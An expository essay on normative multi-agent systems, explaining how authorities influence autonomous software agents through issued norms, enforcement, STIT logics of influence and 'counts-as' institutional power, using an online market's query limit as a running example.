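# Influencing autonomous agents by issuing norms and by informing them of norms

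## Norms, authorities and agents that decide for themselves

An autonomous agent chooses its actions according to its own goals and beliefs. It may be a robot, a trading program, software that books travel for its owner, a person or a firm. Others can influence its choices but cannot make them for it. One way to influence them is through norms, which are general requirements, prohibitions and permissions that apply to a class of agents, who are able to violate them. Human societies rely on norms, and since the 1990s researchers have asked how far software agents could do the same. Their field is called normative multi-agent systems, where a multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) describe the underlying problem as how to make the whole system efficient while respecting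 each agent's autonomy.

Suppose one firm runs an online market, and another firm owns a purchasing agent, a program that looks for cheap components there and orders them. Every price query adds to the load on the market's servers, so the operator rules that no agent may send more than 100 price queries a minute. The purchasing agent runs on its owner's computers, and the operator cannot reprogram it.

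Markets like this are a standard case for norms. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues list the features of agents that make rules worth having. The system cannot control the agents' internal decisions, agents come and go at will, and some are malicious or incompetent. They also act for different principals (the people or organisations they represent), whose goals may conflict.

### Autonomous from whom, and for what

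*Founding Autonomy*, a paper on the theory of agents, defines autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from others with respect to a particular resource it needs and a particular goal, and otherwise it depends on them. The purchasing agent is autonomous from the operator in how often it sends queries, but it depends on the operator for the prices, which are held on the operator's servers. Whatever influence the operator has over the agent comes from that dependence. The agent has much less autonomy from its owner, who can change its budget or code overnight.

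The owner also matters because, as Noriega and colleagues argue, agents of this kind derive their autonomy from their principals, so the rules bind the principals, who bear the consequences. They compare the principal to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. In the market, then, the firm is responsible for its agent's queries, whether or not the agent can understand the rule.

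Many designs for deciding agents use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, from observation or from other agents. Desires, which many authors call goals, are what it would like to bring about. Intentions are the goals and plans it is currently pursuing. The purchasing agent might believe that forty sellers stock a certain bearing, have the goal of buying a thousand of them by Friday, and intend to check all forty sellers every ten seconds. That plan takes 240 queries a minute. Checking every thirty seconds would take 80, but the agent might miss a bargain.

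BDI models contain no social attitudes of their own, according to the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013). If the operator's limit is to change the agent's plan through the agent's own decision, it must therefore enter through the model's existing components, first as something the agent believes and then as something it pursues.

### What a norm contains

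An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids it, and a permission allows it. Philosophers and logicians call these deontic concepts. Andrighetto and colleagues adopt the classification of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that a complete prescription specifies the agent, the action, the circumstances, and whether the action is obligatory, permitted or prohibited.

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use a similar format with a fifth element, the "or else". Their example is a rule that passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The operator's rule fits the same format:

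| Element | The market rule |
|---|---|
| Who | any agent trading in the market |
| Obligatory, prohibited or permitted | prohibited |
| Action | sending more than 100 price queries in a minute |
| Condition | while connected to the market |
| Or else | a fine, if the operator chooses to add one |

The "or else" is usually another norm, such as one requiring whoever exceeds the limit to pay. The agent's owner could violate that norm too, so it may need a further penalty. Winikoff and colleagues note that the sequence ends at a punishment that someone can force on the violator. For example, the operator could close the firm's account without the firm's cooperation.

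Boella and colleagues observe that one can represent obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but apparently not permissions. Winikoff and colleagues leave permissions aside because permissions do not constrain behaviour. Permissions still matter when they lift a prohibition. If the operator allows hospitals' agents 500 queries a minute, it changes how many queries those agents can make without violating a norm.

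A norm differs from a command to one agent. The command "Stop querying now" applies to one agent on one occasion, whereas the limit of 100 applies to every agent in the market, including those that join next year. A norm also differs from a request, because an agent that declines a request has violated nothing. Some regularities in behavior are habits rather than norms. If the purchasing agent slows down at noon because the servers respond slowly then, Andrighetto and colleagues would call that a habit, since it comes from the agent's interaction with its environment and not from any relation to other agents.

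Some norms grow out of shared beliefs about how to behave, without anyone issuing them. Others come from an authority, which is an agent or body that its addressees recognise as entitled to create norms. Andrighetto and colleagues list a legislature, a chosen leader and the operator of a platform as examples. An authority is entitled to regulate only certain subjects and certain agents. For example, the market operator can regulate queries by the agents that trade there, but not what the purchasing firm pays its staff.

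### Blocking an action or responding to it

A railway can put a gate in front of the platform that opens only for a valid ticket. This approach, called regimentation, makes it physically impossible for anyone who must pass the gate to ride without a ticket. The railway can instead use enforcement, leaving the platform open and sending inspectors to fine those without tickets. Violation then stays possible, but somebody detects it and responds. Noriega and colleagues, who credit the technical distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, use the broader word "regulation" for arrangements in which agents could violate a constraint and choose not to. They write that a constraint nobody can break looks less like a norm than like a physical law such as the conservation of energy.

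The market operator could regiment part of its rule by having its servers discard every query after the hundredth. The operator controls only its own machines, so the agent could still send more queries, but they would go unanswered. Noriega and colleagues make the same distinction with a banking example. A bank's software can make it impossible to overdraw an account, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

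Andrighetto and colleagues explain that obligations are harder to regiment than prohibitions. Regimenting a prohibition only requires blocking an action, but regimenting an obligation requires forcing the agent to act. Except in extreme cases, this is impossible with an agent that makes its own decisions. If the market requires buyers to pay within three days, the operator has to rely on consequences, such as holding back the goods until the money arrives or excluding buyers who never pay. The buyer may still decide that something else matters more and keep its money.

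There is also reason to let agents violate rules even where violation could be blocked, because rules meet situations that their makers did not foresee. Winikoff and colleagues mention people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their families, and they count this flexibility as a main advantage of norms over rigid constraints. The same flexibility also lets agents break rules for bad reasons. Working systems tend to combine norms with rigid constraints. In online markets such as eBay, Noriega and colleagues find many conventions fixed in the software alongside norms that users can violate, with the balance depending on practical matters such as efficiency, accountability and risk.

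### What an agent can do with a norm

Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents by their ability to deal with norms. A norm-unaware agent cannot consider norms, though an outside system may regiment its behaviour. A norm-aware agent can choose whether to comply, depending on how well the norm agrees with its goals, how heavy the penalty is and how likely enforcement is. A value-aware agent can also help make and revise norms by reasoning about the values they support.

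An agent can comply with a norm without being aware of it. Suppose the purchasing firm's programmer reads the market's rules and writes a ceiling of 100 queries a minute into the code. The agent will keep to that limit, but it will still send up to 100 after the operator lowers the limit to 60, because nothing in its program represents the limit as a rule. Kampik and colleagues call this kind of norm implicit, meaning that it exists in the agent's behaviour and outsiders cannot discern it any other way. An explicit norm has a representation that agents can refer to, and changing it can affect the whole population at once.

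Winikoff and colleagues specify more exactly what norm-awareness requires. Their test case is an agent that wants to get to work and can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train, where the ticket rule applies. A norm-aware agent should be able to add buying a ticket to its plan, or to travel without one knowing that it may be fined. It should also be able to consider the cost of the ticket or the fine when it first chooses between the train and the car. Alechina, Dastani and Logan likewise describe agents that weigh goals, norms and sanctions before they select a plan, and that will sometimes violate a norm and accept the sanction. By this standard, an agent that obeys every rule because it cannot do otherwise is not norm-aware.

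### From built-in laws to norms an agent can break

Early work in the field gave agents no choice about whether to follow rules. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) treated rules as constraints that designers settle in advance. Their longer journal article, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), starts with the example of mobile robots that share a building but have different programmers. No single person can program them all, and if the robots had to negotiate at every near-collision, they might do little else. A social law, such as keeping to the right of the path, prevents head-on collisions without negotiation, provided every programmer obeys it.

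The choice of law greatly affects how long robots take to travel. On a grid of *n* by *n* points, one law requires all robots to follow a single winding circuit through every point. They never collide, but a robot may need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring point. Under a second law, the grid has one-way streets and priority rules at the junctions. This law assumes that robots can perceive their immediate neighbours and that the number of robots is small relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps then takes *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a remainder that becomes negligible relative to *n* as the grid grows. A trip of length *n* therefore takes about three times as long as it would for a lone robot.

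In the general model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids it. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one for each action. A function *T*(*s*, *a*, *law*) gives the set of states in which an agent may end up if it takes action *a* in state *s* while the law is in force. A stricter law can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so an agent can better predict the results of its own actions when others are less free to act. However, the agent also has fewer actions to choose from. A law is useful if an agent can always find a lawful plan from any one of certain important states to any other, whatever the other agents do. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is in general NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Galimullin and Kuijer, in *Synthesizing Social Laws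 with ATL Conditions*, have since extended the result to laws with much richer conditions.

The model cannot express a violation. Where the law forbids *a* in state *s*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *law*) is the empty set, so the forbidden action has no resulting state. The model therefore cannot represent a robot that drives on the left, or anything the other robots might do about it. Shoham and Tennenholtz knew this, and ended by asking how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, made a similar complaint about computer science in general in 1993. They said specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, when it was important to specify what should happen if it occurred.

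By the end of the decade, researchers were asking different questions. In a 1999 article cited by Boella and colleagues, Rosaria Conte, Rino Falcone and Giovanni Sartor asked how agents can acquire norms, how they can violate them, and how an agent can be autonomous. Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues followed with principles and an architecture in *Deliberative Normative Agents* (2000). Under the definition of the field that Boella and colleagues gave in 2006, agents in a normative multi-agent system can decide whether to follow norms that the system represents explicitly, and the system specifies how far agents can modify those norms.

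### Issuing and informing

An agent can acquire a norm when the market operator issues one or when someone informs the agent of one that already exists. The operator issues the limit of 100 queries a minute by publishing it in the market's rules. Before then, an agent that sent 300 queries a minute violated nothing. A seller who has seen a competitor lose its account might tell the agent about the limit, or the agent might learn of it from the operator's help page. Informing requires no authority because it doesn't create a norm, but the information can be wrong, and a seller who reports a limit of 50 doesn't change the actual limit.

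One announcement often both creates a norm and informs the agents that read it, but agents that join later still need to be informed. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) describes agents that learn of norms from one another or from an authority. Each agent then decides whether to adopt the norm, perhaps immediately or only when a situation arises in which it applies.

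The agent must go through three steps to follow the announced limit. The first is norm recognition, in which the agent comes to believe that the limit is in force. This can fail if the agent never sees the announcement or takes it for advice. The second is norm acceptance, in which the agent makes keeping to the limit one of its goals. An agent can recognise a rule and decline to do this. The third is norm compliance, in which the agent sends at most 100 queries per minute. An agent that has accepted the limit may still exceed it, for instance because two of its processes send queries and neither counts the other's.

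An agent can also comply with a norm that it has not accepted or does not know about. A purchasing agent that never needs more than 40 queries a minute will stay within a limit of 40 whether it has accepted the limit or never heard of it, and the operator's logs will look the same in both cases.

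## Influence that leaves the agent its choice

When the operator's rule changes what the purchasing agent does, it is hard to say what the operator did to the agent. If the operator made the agent slow down, the agent apparently had no choice, but if the agent could have kept sending 240 queries a minute, the operator apparently did not determine what it did. The logic of "seeing to it that" (STIT), a formal theory of what agents bring about by choosing, makes this puzzle precise. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) uses it to define a form of influence in which one agent determines what another will do and the other still chooses.

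### Moments, histories and choices

STIT, which Nuel Belnap and his colleagues developed, treats time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, with one past and possibly many futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one entire course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment, and a statement about what happens there may be true on one history and false on another.

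An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups, with every history in exactly one group (a partition). By choosing, the agent selects a group but not a single history within it, because which history occurs also depends on what others do.

Suppose the purchasing agent must decide whether to check prices every ten seconds or every thirty, while a seller decides whether to cut its price. Four histories pass through this moment:

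| | Seller cuts its price | Seller keeps its price |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks every ten seconds | h1: 240 queries a minute, cheaper bearings | h2: 240 queries a minute, same price |
| Agent checks every thirty seconds | h3: 80 queries a minute, cheaper bearings | h4: 80 queries a minute, same price |

The agent chooses a row and the seller chooses a column. An agent that chooses the lower row sees to it that it sends fewer than 100 queries a minute, because this is true on both histories, h3 and h4. It does not see to it that bearings get cheaper, even if h3 comes about, because the same choice could have led to h4.

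Logicians call this basic notion Chellas STIT, after Brian Chellas. Oddly, it implies that the agent also sees to it that seven is prime, because seven is prime on all four histories. Deliberative STIT avoids this by also requiring that the outcome be false on at least one history through the moment. Staying under 100 queries meets this requirement, since the agent goes over 100 on h1 and h2. Lorini and Sartor prefer the deliberative version as an account of action because they hold that nobody brings about something inevitable.

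Two assumptions govern how the choices of several agents combine. First, choices that agents make at the same moment are independent, so every combination of a row and a column in the table is possible, and the seller cannot take away the agent's options while the agent is choosing. Second, no agent can choose now between two histories that separate only later. If two histories both pass through tomorrow's moment of decision, no one can select one over the other today.

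### Why nobody can see to another agent's act

Lorini and Sartor proved that an operator can never see to it that an agent will slow down if slowing down is to be the agent's own deliberative act. The natural definition of influence, as seeing to it that the agent will act, therefore fails for such acts.

Suppose the operator sees to it today that the agent will deliberatively stay under 100 queries tomorrow. Because the agent's act is deliberative, there must be some history through tomorrow's moment on which the agent goes over 100. Today that history has not yet separated from the actual one, so the operator cannot choose between them, and the operator's choice must contain both. That choice therefore does not guarantee that the agent will stay under 100, which contradicts the supposition.

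Their solution starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that people act freely if they would have acted otherwise had they chosen to. A choice can be free in this sense and still have causes, including the agent's preferences and changes others have made to its situation. They also quote Leibniz, who wrote that precepts backed by punishment and reward are "included in the order of causes which make an action exist".

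Lorini and Sartor therefore mark some of each agent's choices as rational, which means only that they agree with the agent's own preferences. Every agent has at least one rational choice at every moment. Agent *i* then influences agent *j* to bring about an outcome if *i* sees to it that, at the next moment, every rational choice of *j*'s deliberatively brings the outcome about. The symbols build up to this in steps, with φ standing for the outcome:

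| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [i stit]φ | *i*'s choice guarantees φ, whatever the others do |
| □φ | φ is true on every history through this moment |
| [i dstit]φ | [i stit]φ and not □φ: *i* deliberatively sees to it that φ |
| Xφ | φ is true at the next moment |
| [j rdstit]φ | if *j*'s choice is rational, then [j dstit]φ |
| [i infl j]φ | [i stit]X[j rdstit]φ: *i* influences *j* to bring about φ |

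The impossibility proof does not apply to this definition, because the operator's choice can still include the history on which the agent goes over 100, provided that the agent acts against its own preferences on that history.

"Rational" has no moral meaning in this logic. An agent that takes a bribe because it prefers the money is making a rational choice, so the definition covers bribes and threats as well as fines for polluters. Lorini and Sartor intend this, and suggest adding a logic of obligation to distinguish permissible influence from impermissible influence.

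### Removing options, adding them and changing their worth

In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. The first agent, here called Ada, eats one, and then Ben eats one. Ben prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. If Ada eats the apple, Ben can still choose between the banana and the pear, but only the banana is a rational choice. Ada has therefore influenced him to eat the banana.

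The basic definition of influence requires only that Ada's choice be enough to produce Ben's. Suppose Ben likes bananas best and Ada can choose only between the apple and the pear. Ben will eat the banana in either case, but Ada still counts as influencing him to do so. Lorini and Sartor exclude such cases from strong influence by also requiring that *i* could have acted so that a rational *j* would not necessarily have produced the outcome. With Ben's original preferences, Ada's influence is strong because he would have eaten the apple if she had left it.

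The same distinction applies when the operator announces a limit of 100 queries a minute to the purchasing agent that never needs more than 40. The operator influences that agent under the basic definition but not under the strong one. An operator that wants to know whether its rule works should use the strong definition.

Ada removed an option. She could also have added one, for example by putting a mango on the table if Ben likes mangoes even better than apples. Or she could have kept the same fruits and made eating the pear worth more to him by promising him a euro for it.

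Software agents can respond to promises in the same way. Suppose a seller's bot can publish its delivery times or keep them private, and publishing uses computing time worth 2 credits. Without a promise, the bot keeps them private. If the operator promises 5 credits for publishing, publishing becomes 3 credits better than keeping them private and is the bot's only rational choice. If the operator promises exactly 2 credits, the two choices are equally good, so both are rational. The bot may well publish, but the operator has not influenced it to do so.

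One of Monderer and Tennenholtz's main points in *K-Implementation* (2011) is that an operator may get the behaviour it wants by promising payments that never fall due. The operator in their model is an outside party that cannot change the rules of a game, force anyone's behaviour or prohibit any option. It can only commit itself to payments that depend on what all the players do. They assume that players avoid dominated strategies, which are options that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Large enough payments can produce any outcome, so they ask how little the operator can pay to get the one it wants.

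Suppose two bots must each connect to an east or a west server. Each gains 5 if they use different servers and 2 if they share one, and the operator wants bot A on east and bot B on west. The operator promises A an extra 10 if both end up on east, and B an extra 10 if both end up on west. East is now better for A whatever B does. A gets 12 instead of 5 if B is on east, and 5 instead of 2 if B is on west. Likewise, west is better for B whatever A does. The bots therefore connect to different servers, as the operator wanted, and the operator owes them nothing because neither condition for payment is met. The scheme depends on the bots trusting the promises, so Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the party making them is reliable.

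### The operator's rule as influence

The limit of 100 queries works mainly by changing what the purchasing agent's options are worth to it. Before the rule, the agent prefers to check prices every ten seconds. Suppose the operator announces the limit with a fine that is certain to follow a violation and exceeds whatever faster checking can earn. The agent can still check every ten seconds, but checking every thirty is now its only rational choice. The operator has strongly influenced it to slow down, because without the rule it would have checked faster.

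Without a fine, whether a norm influences an agent depends on the agent's preferences. If a program ranks every lawful plan above every unlawful one, the operator can influence it through institutional power alone, meaning its capacity under the market's rules to create obligations by an announcement. The announcement makes one of the program's plans unlawful without changing its preferences. A program that ranks plans only by price and delivery date will carry on as before, although the norm applies equally to it.

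An operator can also influence an agent through its owner. Lorini and Sartor prove that *i* influences *j* to influence *k* exactly when *i* influences *j* to ensure that, one moment later, every rational choice of *k*'s brings about the outcome. In the market, the fine falls on the purchasing firm, which might respond by raising the cost that its agent assigns to each query, so that the agent chooses to send fewer. If the firm instead rewrites the code so that the agent cannot send more than 100, the operator has influenced the firm, but neither of them has influenced the agent, because the agent no longer has a choice.

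The operator could also offer a feed that returns all forty sellers' prices for one query. An agent that prefers the feed will stop polling the sellers one by one. The feed adds an option and may solve the operator's problem without any norm.

### Does blocking an act count?

The formula [i infl j]φ is poorly suited to prohibitions, because influencing *j* towards "not φ" means getting *j* to guarantee that φ is false. No single purchasing agent can guarantee that the servers will not be overloaded, because other agents may overload them. It can only refrain from overloading them itself. Influence towards inaction therefore needs a separate definition, [i stit]X(R*j* → ¬[j dstit]φ), where R*j* means "*j*'s choice is rational". Under this definition, *i* sees to it that, at the next moment, if *j*'s choice is rational, *j* does not deliberatively bring φ about.

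This definition wrongly counts blocking an agent as influencing it. If the operator disconnects the agent, none of the agent's choices overloads the servers, so none of its rational choices does. Requiring that *j* can still bring φ about, ◇[j dstit]φ, excludes this case. (The diamond means "on at least one history through the moment".) Similarly, Lorini and Sartor's account of influence towards action requires that the other agent can still avoid the outcome. The added requirement also gives the right result in the fruit example. By eating the apple, Ada influences Ben to eat the banana but not to leave the apple alone, because there is no apple left.

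The same technical measure can block one act and influence another. If the market's servers discard every query after the hundredth, the operator has blocked the agent from getting more answers, but not from sending more queries. If sending a query takes any effort or resources, the agent will prefer to stop, so the operator has influenced it to stop sending. If sending takes none, both choices are rational and the agent may keep sending unanswered queries.

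Others use "influence" more widely. In *Modéliser les interactions entre agents*, a French analysis of responsibility in drone systems, Demolombe (2018) counts making an act materially impossible as a way of influencing the person who would have done it. The narrower definition, which requires that the agent keep its choice, is more useful for studying norms because it preserves the distinction between regimentation and enforcement, which depends on whether violation remains possible.

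### Rules that only make compliance likelier

Suppose the operator sets a fine just large enough to make the two checking speeds equally good for the purchasing agent. The agent always checked every ten seconds before the fine, and now it does so about half the time, which halves the number of violations. Yet by Lorini and Sartor's definition, the operator has not influenced the agent, because one of the agent's rational choices still breaks the rule.

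Demolombe offers a weaker definition that covers this case. For each performance of an act, he considers the world in which it begins, the world that results, and the world that would have resulted without the act, all else being equal. An act causes an outcome if, for every performance, the outcome follows and would have been absent without the act. It influences the outcome if this is true of at least one performance.

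His main example is a commander who orders a lieutenant to activate a drone by pressing a button. The order always creates an obligation to press the button, but the lieutenant sometimes disobeys. The order therefore causes the obligation but only influences the pressing. Likewise, the operator's announcement is certain to change what agents ought to do, but it may not change what they actually do.

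Demolombe also ranks acts by strength. One act influences an outcome more strongly than another if it works in every case where the other works and in at least one more. A fine of 50 euros would normally be stronger than one of 20. Many pairs of acts can't be ranked this way. If a fine slows down agents that are short of money and a public list of violators slows down agents whose owners care about reputation, neither measure is stronger, even if the fine affects a thousand agents and the list affects three.

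The weak definition has the opposite fault to the strict one, since a notice that once slowed down a single agent counts as influence on that outcome, just as a fine that nearly always works does. Neither definition includes probabilities, which an operator would need to say how much a rule reduces the load. The strict definition is still useful for deciding whether an agent with known preferences will comply.

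The two accounts also disagree about programs. Demolombe holds that artificial agents act on one another only through causation, and that when people say a drone "chooses" a target, its designers have made the choice. Lorini and Sartor require only that an agent have alternatives and preferences among them, and the purchasing agent has both. Demolombe's formal definitions do not clearly support his restriction. He calls it influence when the same message in the same situation sometimes produces an act and sometimes does not, and a program with a random element meets that condition.

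### Making another agent act, and trying to

An older family of logics, founded by Stig Kanger and Ingmar Pörn, can represent one agent making another act. Its central operator, E, relates an agent to a result without representing time or the particular action. Eaφ means that agent *a* brings it about that φ. EaEbφ means that *a* brings it about that *b* brings it about that φ, or simply that *a* makes *b* do it.

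Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, criticizes Belnap's original STIT for making EaEbφ impossible when a and b are different agents, since this excludes at least some forms of direct control. Lorini and Sartor answer that the impossibility is correct, because an outcome counts as the result of an agent's action only if it might not have come about otherwise. They add that a logic without time cannot describe how an earlier act restricts a later one. The E operator conveniently records that a manager made a clerk sign a form, but it does not show whether the manager ordered the clerk to sign, paid for the signature or guided the clerk's hand, and these differences matter for autonomy.

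The E operator also causes a problem when combined with obligation. If *a* makes *b* do something, then *b* does it. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. So if a regulator obliges the market operator to make the purchasing agent slow down, the purchasing agent is obliged to slow down, even if nobody has imposed any duty on it. Carmo calls this clearly unacceptable and suggests weakening the logic of obligation. STIT influence reduces the problem, because influencing an agent to slow down does not entail that it slows down. It would still follow from the operator's duty that it ought to be the case that the agent slows down if it acts rationally, which is a strange result.

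Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, added two distinctions to the E tradition, one between direct and indirect action and the other between successful action and action that may fail. For action that may fail, they introduced an operator H, which Carmo explains as an attempt. Haφ means that *a* has tried to bring about φ, which does not imply that φ is true. An agent has effective control over a result if its attempts to bring it about succeed.

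Santos and colleagues also combined these operators with a logic of obligation, so that one agent can influence another by using a normative power. The market operator brings it about that the purchasing agent is obliged to slow down, and thereby attempts to bring it about that the agent does slow down. The market operator succeeds in creating the obligation, but the attempt may fail. Demolombe later found the same division in the commander's order. This approach describes issuing a norm more directly than STIT influence does, since the obligation appears in the formula, but it gives no reason why the agent should respond to the obligation, as Lorini and Sartor's rational choices do.

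### What the agent believes

Suppose a fine already makes it irrational to exceed the limit, but the purchasing agent has never heard of it. A seller tells the agent about the fine, and the agent slows down. The seller has not changed the agent's options or the fine. By Lorini and Sartor's definition, slowing down was the agent's only rational choice before the seller spoke, so the seller has no strong influence on the agent.

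Their 2014 logic has no operator for belief, and it marks choices as rational without deriving this from what agents want or know. When the two researchers returned to influence in 2021, they left changes in beliefs and preferences to later work. The definition therefore does not cover informing an agent of a norm or persuading it to care about the norm.

Giving someone information can count as influence under Demolombe's definition. If a lieutenant cannot activate a drone without a code, a commander who tells him the code gives him an option he lacked. Demolombe also counts letting someone know, or making them believe, that an act will bring an advantage. His definition covers both cases because it considers only whether the influencer's act made a difference to the outcome, not how. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish an agent that slows down after learning of a real fine from one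 that slows down after hearing of an invented one.

*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, 2022) comes closer to describing the agent's inner workings. It builds STIT from two basic relations, control and attempt, and allows one to apply to the other. One agent can control whether another attempts to change something, or can attempt to change whether the other attempts it. The logic can therefore describe a seller that gets the purchasing agent to try a slower speed. But it takes control over an attempt as given, whereas an account of informing would have to explain that control by what the agent came to believe.

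### Control, and responsibility for not using it

An agent that influences another may share responsibility for what the other does. Demolombe points out that when a commander orders a lieutenant to press a button, nobody can be sure beforehand that the lieutenant will obey. Once the lieutenant has pressed it because of the order, one can say that the order caused the act on this occasion. An army may then attribute the lieutenant's act to the commander, and the commander's act to the army itself. Demolombe allows that the penalty for influencing a forbidden act could be lower than the penalty for causing it outright.

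It is harder to say when an agent is responsible for influence it did not exert. Lorini and Sartor (2021) treat control over another agent as the ability to influence it. In the notation above, *i* has control over *j* with regard to φ if ◇[i infl j]φ, meaning that *i* has an available choice that would influence *j* to bring φ about.

A platform might let sellers' bots exchange private messages with buyers, and some bots might use the messages to make false claims about their goods. The platform could scan the messages and impose fines large enough to make honesty every bot's only rational choice. Because it could do this, it has control over the bots' honesty even if it never scans a message. If it does nothing and a bot cheats a buyer, the bot has broken the rule against false claims, and the platform has failed to use its power to prevent the cheating.

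In STIT, the platform can see to something by choosing to do nothing. Similarly, if someone decides not to press the button that fires a drone, STIT implies that this choice brought about the drone's not firing. Demolombe objects because he thinks that only an action somebody performed can be a cause. On his view, the platform's inaction did not cause the fraud, and anyone who wants to blame the platform must show that it had a duty to act. Courts often reason this way about omissions, and it seems the safer way to reason about platforms too, since a platform could influence its users in many ways that nobody expects it to use.

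Control over other agents can nevertheless make someone responsible when otherwise nobody would be. Suppose two bots overload a server at the same time, and either would have overloaded it alone. Neither could have prevented the failure by holding back, so neither is responsible on the usual test. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, where a rule is broken and no individual could have prevented it. An operator that could have influenced both bots to hold back could have prevented the failure, so the operator would be responsible.

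An agent may also be to blame for keeping quiet, even if it had no control. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) gives a logic for cases in which one group knew how another could have prevented an outcome. In its example, a man named Poddar killed a woman named Tatiana. The university knew that Poddar was at the peak of a depression and could estimate when he might attack, so it knew how her parents could protect her. The formula does not include what the parents preferred or whether they would have acted on a warning. This kind of blame requires less than control does, because the university only had to know of a means open to the parents. Similarly, a seller that knows how a competitor could avoid losing its account could be to blame in this sense for not telling the competitor, although the seller cannot set fines or limits.

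The platform might reply that scanning private messages would have violated the buyers' privacy, and that privacy mattered more than preventing fraud. The excuse that a weightier value required otherwise holds only if the two values really conflicted. Privacy would explain why the platform did not scan messages, but it would not excuse doing nothing if the platform could have made honesty just as attractive by taking a deposit from each seller.

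Defining control in terms of values also creates a problem. If a platform has control when it can influence the bots to respect every value active in a situation, it meets this condition trivially when no value is active. Even a platform that cannot influence any bot would then have control over all of them. Before blaming a platform for not using its control, one therefore has to establish which value was at stake and how the platform could have influenced the bots to respect it.

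## Issuing a norm: when an authority's words create an obligation

When the market operator posts the limit of 100 queries on its rules page, the notice creates an obligation because the market's rules give the operator institutional power. A seller that posted the same words on its own page would not create an obligation.

### How one act counts as another

A chairperson can close a meeting by banging the table with a wooden mallet, but if a guest does the same, the meeting continues. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt use this example in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* to separate banging the table from closing the meeting. These are two acts, even when one person performs both with a single movement, and a rule of the institution connects them only for someone who has the power to close the meeting. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context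 C" and called them constitutive, because they create what they are about. Without the rules of an auction, for example, a raised hand is not a bid. The limit of 100 is a different sort of rule, since agents could already send queries before anyone limited them.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot put "counts as" into logic in 1996. They built on the operator E, for "brings it about that", and added a conditional that holds only within an institution *s*. As Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, present it, *i*'s power to produce B by means of A is written:

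E*i* A ⇒*s* E*i* B

In the market, *i* is the operator, A is "the notice is on the rules page" and B is "every trading agent must stay within 100 queries a minute". No such conditional holds for the seller. A second kind of link starts from an act that is already institutional. Governatori and Rotolo's example is a contract that one person makes in another's name, which has the same effects as if the other person had made it. The operator could use this kind of link to let a load manager set the limit each morning.

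The link can fail even when the right agent performs the right act. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, but perhaps not if the bidder is also scratching his head. Classical logic handles this badly, because if A implies B, then A together with anything else still implies B. Governatori and Rotolo therefore use defeasible rules, whose conclusions stand unless contrary evidence defeats them. Suppose the market has three:

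- r1: if the operator posts a limit, the limit is in force.
- r2: if the notice bears the word "draft", the limit is not in force.
- r3: if the board has confirmed the draft, the limit is in force.

Rule r2 takes priority over r1, and r3 over r2. An agent can conclude that the limit is in force if an applicable rule supports that conclusion, there is no strict proof of the opposite, and each applicable rule against it is outranked by an applicable rule in favour. A draft notice therefore does not put the limit in force until the board confirms it. The logic also has "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but never establish one. If the notice was posted while intruders were in the operator's servers, a defeater could stop the agent from concluding that the limit is in force without making it conclude that there is no limit.

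Artikis and his co-authors specify an artificial society on four levels, which come apart in the operator's case:

| Level | In the market |
|---|---|
| Physical capability | The operator's staff can edit the rules page, and so can an intruder with the password |
| Institutional power | Only an edit by the operator changes the limit |
| Permission | The operator has promised a week's notice and may not change the limit sooner |
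| Enforcement | An operator that breaks the promise owes each trader a refund of fees |

If the operator changes the limit overnight, it breaks its promise, but the new limit still binds, because the promise restricts the operator's permission, not its power. The market's designers could instead have made a week's notice a condition of the power. An overnight change would then have no effect, and an agent that ignored it would not be violating a norm. Artikis and colleagues find no fixed relation between power and permission. In some societies agents are always permitted to exercise their powers, while in others it is useful to forbid an act that would still take effect.

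An act counts as valid if the agent had the power to perform it at that time. Designers can therefore make an unwanted act invalid instead of preventing it. For example, an auction house can block the transmission of forbidden bids, or it can change the definition of a valid bid so that forbidden ones still arrive but have no effect. Similarly, the operator cannot stop a seller from announcing limits, but it doesn't need to, because the announcements are invalid.

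One way to program this is to list who may issue which norms. A 2010 model by Nir Oren and colleagues gives each power a field of "mandators", so that an entry for professors means that any professor can, for example, oblige a student to write a conference paper. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt object that the model doesn't explain what it is to exercise the power, which is mentioned only in the English gloss on the symbol. A list of mandators is enough to reject a seller's notice, but it can't be used to tell whether the operator's chief engineer, who is on the list, is issuing a norm by complaining in a chat room that nobody should be sending more than 50 queries.

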